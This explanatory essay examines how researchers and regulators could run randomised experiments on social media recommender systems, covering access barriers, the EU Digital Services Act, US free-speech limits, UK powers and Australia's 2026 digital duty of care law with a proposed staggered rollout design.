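TikTok could have measured the tool's effect without deceiving anyone by showing a random half of users a message about it and giving the real tool to everyone who pressed the button. Suppose the message raised use of the tool from 2% to 12% and cut average viewing by 0.5 minutes a day. If the message had no other effect on viewing, the tool would have cut viewing by 0.5/0.10 = 5 minutes a day among the people who used it because of the message.

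### Research without access to the algorithm

If companies have reasons not to look for harm or publish what they find, outsiders might do so instead, but Greene, Martens and Shmueli argue in *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research* that academics are "effectively barred" from studying how platforms change people's behaviour. They are especially concerned about systems that use reinforcement learning, which try out actions on users and learn which ones produce the desired response. To study such a system, researchers need to know what it showed each user and how it reacted to each of the user's responses.

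Even a randomised experiment can go wrong without that information. Greene and colleagues discuss a trial on a dating site that let some people browse profiles anonymously. Anonymous browsing reduced their matches, because the people they visited could no longer see that someone was interested. But the site's recommender might have used these visits to suggest the anonymous visitors to the people they had looked at. This would have partly cancelled the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

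Academics who work with a company have to accept its choice of users, region and dates, while those who work without one can lose access to data at any time. For example, David Martens had collected Facebook likes from over 6,500 consenting people in Belgium to study politics and taste. Reviewers suggested follow-up work, but he couldn't do it because Facebook cut off access to the data in August 2018.

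Outsiders have now run large feed experiments with paid volunteers and browser extensions, so it is too strong to say they are "effectively barred" from running them. But these methods leave the platform's learning system running. If an extension moves hostile posts down on X, people will click on other things, and X's recommender will learn from those clicks and may send the extension different posts. The experiment then measures the combined effect of the extension and X's response to it. To separate the two, researchers would have to control what the recommender learns from, and on X only the company can do that.

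## Laws that open or close experiments to outsiders

Only a platform can control what its recommender learns during an experiment, but a law could require platforms to run experiments that outsiders design. Thorburn and colleagues argue that this would be the most useful kind of transparency for regulators.

Suppose a regulator is thinking of banning autoplay for teenagers because it might keep them up at night. An experiment could show whether it does. If it doesn't, a ban would restrict companies without improving teenagers' sleep. An experiment could also show whether another change, such as a pause after every fifth video, works better. Thorburn and colleagues add that strong evidence would shift public debate from whether to blame social media to how particular designs affect people.

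They also think experiments would allow better laws. A ban on autoplay would not cover whatever feature replaced it, and might prohibit harmless uses such as playing the next song on an album. A law that limited sleep loss would cover any design, but a regulator could enforce it only by measuring how much sleep each design causes users to lose.

This case is strongest for changes whose effects appear within months, and weaker for effects that build up over years or spread through a whole society, which experiments on individuals often miss. Regulators also have questions that need no experiment, such as whether a platform removed illegal posts after people reported them. Thorburn and colleagues accept that different kinds of transparency serve different needs.

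They sketch a law under which an existing scientific body, such as the US National Science Foundation, would choose the experiments. Each proposal would also go through ordinary ethics review, which usually requires participants' explicit consent. Academic funders, the platforms or both could pay. Outside researchers would frame the question and work with the platform's employees, who know its systems.

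This resembles Meta's partnership with academics in 2020, except that the company could no longer choose which experiments to allow. Researchers would still depend on its staff to tell them what was possible, so a law would probably need to make companies answer researchers' questions fully.

### Data, past results and new experiments

A law can let outsiders see a platform's data, see the results of its past experiments, or order new experiments. What outsiders can learn depends heavily on which of these the law allows.

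In the autoplay example, researchers with access to data could check whether teenagers who use autoplay watch more after midnight. But those who turned it off may already have cared about sleep. Researchers with access to past results might find a test that assigned autoplay at random. That would be much better evidence, if the company had run such a test and recorded late-night viewing. Researchers with the power to order an experiment could choose what to change and for how long, and ask the participants how they slept.

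Past results could still be very useful. According to Thorburn and colleagues, the documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook mention tests of engagement-based ranking against a chronological feed, and of removing most of the platform's safety measures. Few public experiments are as large or as realistic. But outsiders can't easily ask for the results of experiments they don't know about.

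Thorburn and colleagues also worry that forced disclosure could discourage companies from testing their effects on society. Companies already have reasons not to look for harm, and a company that must publish every result on well-being can comply by never measuring it. It can't as easily stop measuring engagement, because it needs that data to run its business. A disclosure law on its own might produce plenty of evidence about viewing time but very little about harm. Thorburn and colleagues therefore want outsiders to have at least some power to start experiments.

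### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to these platforms' internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and make their results public free of charge. Their research must concern "systemic risks", which include risks to elections, public health and children.

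If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. The first ground is a problem for anyone who wants a new experiment, since its data don't exist until someone runs it. Thorburn and colleagues thought Article 40 was unlikely to let researchers request such data.

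Before the European Commission wrote the detailed rules, a group of experts tried to persuade it to go further. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Governance Policy Brief*, asked for a right for approved researchers to run their own A/B tests. (Stray co-wrote this brief too, so it is not an independent endorsement of his argument with Thorburn and Bengani.) The process would resemble a drug trial:

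1. Officials invite proposals and choose a limited number on scientific and ethical grounds.
2. Researchers register the chosen test publicly and declare any conflicts of interest.
3. Where the company has a simulated version of its platform, the researchers first try the change there, without real users.
4. The company's own evaluators then try it.
5. If the experience seems acceptable, the researchers run the test on users who have explicitly agreed to take part.

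Knott and colleagues argue that such tests would be safe for companies and users, because researchers need only average results, not the platform's code or anyone's personal data. This is mostly right, but an average for a very small group can reveal something about its members. Researchers could reduce that risk with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures.

Researchers have changed real feeds with browser extensions, although extensions don't work on phones. The brief therefore overstates the case when it also calls A/B tests inside companies the only effective way to test what recommenders cause.

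The Commission did not adopt the proposal. The rules it issued in July 2025 (a delegated act) let researchers request data, and they include A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request. Platforms must also publish an overview of the data they hold, which should help researchers who don't know what to request, though an overview with a few examples is much less useful to them than a list of experiments. Under EU law, approved researchers can therefore request data and past results, but they cannot order new experiments.

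Platforms have resisted even the weakest of these powers. A separate part of Article 40 covers data that anyone can already see, such as public posts and their numbers of likes. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get such data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, including obstructing this kind of access. Companies that resist sharing public data are likely to dispute requests for their experiments too.

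Auditors may have more power than researchers. Article 37 requires each large platform to pay for an independent audit every year. Knott and colleagues point out that the Commission's rules for these audits define the auditors' tests as including "measurements, experiments or other checks". An auditor could therefore argue for a randomised experiment. The audit covers only compliance with the DSA, but the DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, and Thorburn and colleagues think these risks cover most of the experiments outsiders would want.

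The rules allow auditors to experiment but don't require them to. An auditor paid by the platform has little reason to propose an expensive test that might embarrass its client. Knott and colleagues argue that auditors also need established methods, which researchers would have to develop through experiments of their own.

The DSA might also support an order from the Commission itself. Article 35 lists "testing and adapting" recommender systems among the ways to reduce risks, but a platform could say that it had chosen another.

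### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

In 2024 Minnesota passed the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which from 1 July 2025 requires platforms to release the results of experiments they have run. Thorburn and colleagues supported the aim but were unsure whether the law would survive in court. Because it covers only experiments that companies choose to run, the law also discourages them from testing for harm.

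The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill in the US Senate, would make platforms cooperate with research projects approved by the National Science Foundation. Its draft text did not mention experiments, and the bill had stalled by June 2024. Thorburn and colleagues model their own sketch on it because it already contains a process for approving researchers.

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to ordering platforms to run experiments is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people or companies express something. A newspaper can refuse an order to move a story to its front page. If ranking posts is a similar editorial choice, the government can't easily order a platform to rank them differently, even for a temporary experiment that academics designed without government influence.

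In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, the Supreme Court gave platforms a strong argument of this kind. The majority wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content rules to a feed, but left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

Real recommenders are hard to place on either side of that line. X's ranking system predicts users' behaviour, but people seem to set the weights by hand. An order to double the penalty for "not interested" would change one of those weights. X could argue that the weight expresses its judgement about what makes a good feed, and the government could reply that it only helps the system respond to users.

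Disclosure laws are easier to defend because they do not regulate the feed itself, but they can still fail. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that X was likely to win its challenge to parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish how many minutes an experiment added to average viewing may have a better chance of surviving a challenge, because that number is a plainer fact than a definition of hate speech.

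Thorburn and colleagues suggest another route, through private contracts. If users sue a platform for breaking a promise not to cause some harm, the platform might run an experiment to defend itself, without anyone having ordered it to change its ranking. But this works only if the platform makes a specific promise, and a platform that expects to lose has no reason to run the test.

A law could also protect outsiders who experiment without the platform's help, for example by stopping companies from suing researchers for using automated accounts or browser extensions. This would probably raise fewer free-speech problems, because the government wouldn't be telling the platform how to rank anything.

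### A power on paper in the UK

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows the government to make regulations requiring platforms to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Researchers get no access until ministers make those regulations, and the power's usefulness depends on what they require. They could presumably cover the results of past experiments, but a power to demand information is a poor basis for ordering a platform to change its feed for a new experiment.

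Teach Us Consent, the group behind a successful campaign in Australia, is campaigning in the UK for users to be able to choose whether a recommender controls their feed. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), the UK government responded by pointing to its planned social media ban for under-16s. Letting users choose wouldn't by itself give researchers new evidence.

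### Australia's choice of feeds

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a law that creates a "digital duty of care", under which online services must protect people from foreseeable serious harm. Channel 4 News reports that the law will require platforms to notify new and existing users and ask whether their default feed should be a recommended one or show only the accounts they follow. The choice is for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media.

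Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but return to recommendations the next time someone opens them. According to GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026), the government's plan will make the user's choice last between visits. The plan covers which accounts supply the posts, not the order in which they appear, so a platform could offer a feed of followed accounts and still rank it by predicted engagement. Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026) is therefore inaccurate in calling the change a switch to chronological defaults.

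The government announced a 12-month transition, so the duty should take effect around the end of 2027. The law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how it will work, and the government is still consulting on those rules. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), published in September, defines recommender features broadly. A service has a "recommender feature" if it can select material using any information associated with a user's account and show that material to the user. Read literally, this includes a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account.

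The draft also states that recommender features "are taken to have negative behavioural impacts", and bars social media services from using such features on under-16s. It thus treats these impacts as given by definition, though experiments have only begun to test for them. Legislators may reasonably protect children before the evidence is complete, but under this wording a company could not avoid the rule by showing that its own recommender was harmless.

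For adults, the draft gives companies some reasons to test. They would have to assess their risks in writing every year, and before any change that could create new risks. They would also have to record how well they expected their safety measures to work and on what basis. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, could demand these assessments and other documents relevant to compliance, probably including the results of past experiments. An A/B test would be an obvious basis for an assessment, but the draft doesn't require companies to run one.

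The draft also makes ignorance less useful as a defence, because the steps a company must take depend partly on what it "knows, or ought reasonably to know" about a harm. A company that could easily have run a test might therefore be liable for harm it chose not to look for.

A late amendment, however, may make companies more reluctant to produce internal test results. To get the law through the Senate, the government agreed to let users sue companies directly for damages, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports, and those users' lawyers will want to see the results.

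### Bots with legal protection

In July 2026, before the draft appeared, researchers writing for the University of Queensland (2026) asked for legal protection from retaliation by platforms, data they could export and publish on without restriction, and stronger rights for Australians to donate their own data to research.

The draft partly met the first request. It would let approved researchers use "sock puppet identities" (false identities on an online service), even if the platform's terms forbade them. Researchers could create accounts, record what they saw and test how the service responded to their actions. No one could sue them for doing this in good faith. The bill still contained these provisions in November, at the time of the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), but Parliament changed it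 further before passing it.

This gives researchers a limited power to run new experiments. They could compare bots on YouTube, for example, but the draft wouldn't stop YouTube from detecting and closing the bots' accounts.

The protection would not cover an experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit. The draft would let researchers engage with real users only as far as necessary to keep an account open, so they could not use false identities to try to change people's minds. The protection also would not cover volunteers who use a browser extension with their own accounts, because they are not using false identities.

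The draft leaves most details of data access to later rules. Only people who work for an Australian university could become approved researchers, which would exclude many journalists and charities. An ethics committee would have to approve each project, and platforms could charge no more than the reasonable cost of providing the data. The draft does not mention a right to order a change to the ranking.

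### A sudden start or a staged one

Hutchinson expects other countries to watch Australia as a kind of trial. The law will change the options of millions of people, so it is a much larger intervention than any experiment with paid volunteers. But if every user gets the choice in the same week, its effect will be hard to measure.

Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app in November 2027. The law then takes effect, and the choice of feeds lowers average use by 2 minutes while the summer holidays raise it by 6. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise of 4 minutes, and critics would say the law had backfired. Researchers could try to account for the holidays by comparing Australia with New Zealand, which has summer at the same time. That works only if use in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the law, and an election or an app redesign in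 one of them could easily prevent that.

Comparing people who choose different feeds would be no better, as Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter suggests.

A randomised start would avoid both problems. A platform could send the notification to a random half of its users in September 2027 and to the rest when the law takes effect. If the September group then averages 58 minutes a day and the other group 60, the notification has lowered use by 2 minutes, because holidays, elections and redesigns affect both groups equally.

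Researchers could use the same data to estimate the effect of the new feed on people who take it up. If the notification led 20% of the September group to switch feeds and affected nobody else, the new feed lowered those people's use by 2/0.20 = 10 minutes a day. The 2 minutes are the policy's average effect on everyone who gets the choice. A government that mistook them for the effect of the feed itself might conclude that the feed hardly matters, when the real problem was that few people chose it.

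Existing and new users may respond differently. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithm off had little effect on people who had used it for years, possibly because they still followed the accounts it had led them to. New users don't have such a list, so their first choice might matter more. But a new user who follows nobody would have an empty feed without recommendations, which is a strong reason to choose them. Surveys and results for the two groups would need to be separate.

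Giving each user a separate start date would still miss some of the effects users have on each other. The government could capture more of these effects by giving whole towns different start dates, since many friends live near each other. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design, in which more places get the change at each step until all of them have it.

The experiment would need many towns. If the government instead picked three of Australia's six states to go first, there would be only 20 possible combinations. Even a result in which the three early states had the three largest falls in use would happen by chance once in 20 times. With a few hundred towns, one unusual place would matter much less.

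Neither design would fully show how creators adapt. A comedian in Melbourne with viewers worldwide has little reason to change style because some Australians get a different feed. A local politician or newspaper has more reason, but mainly once most of its audience has the choice. A national start is better for studying these reactions, though researchers would then have to compare results over time or with other countries. A random early start followed by the national one could provide both kinds of evidence.

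The transition year is a good time to run this experiment because no one would get the choice later than the law requires. After the deadline, keeping a control group without it would deny people something they are legally entitled to. The duty doesn't apply before then, so an early start would have to be voluntary. Alternatively, the minister could write staggered dates into the rules, though some people would then have to wait. The September draft lets the minister specify services and tools by reference to "any matter", which may be broad enough to allow this, though it doesn't mention experiments.

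If the regulator assigned the dates at random and published its method, researchers would not need the power to order an experiment. They could measure the effect of the choice with ordinary data access, as long as the data included each user's assigned date. To learn about sleep or well-being, they would also need to survey people in both groups before the second group got its notification.
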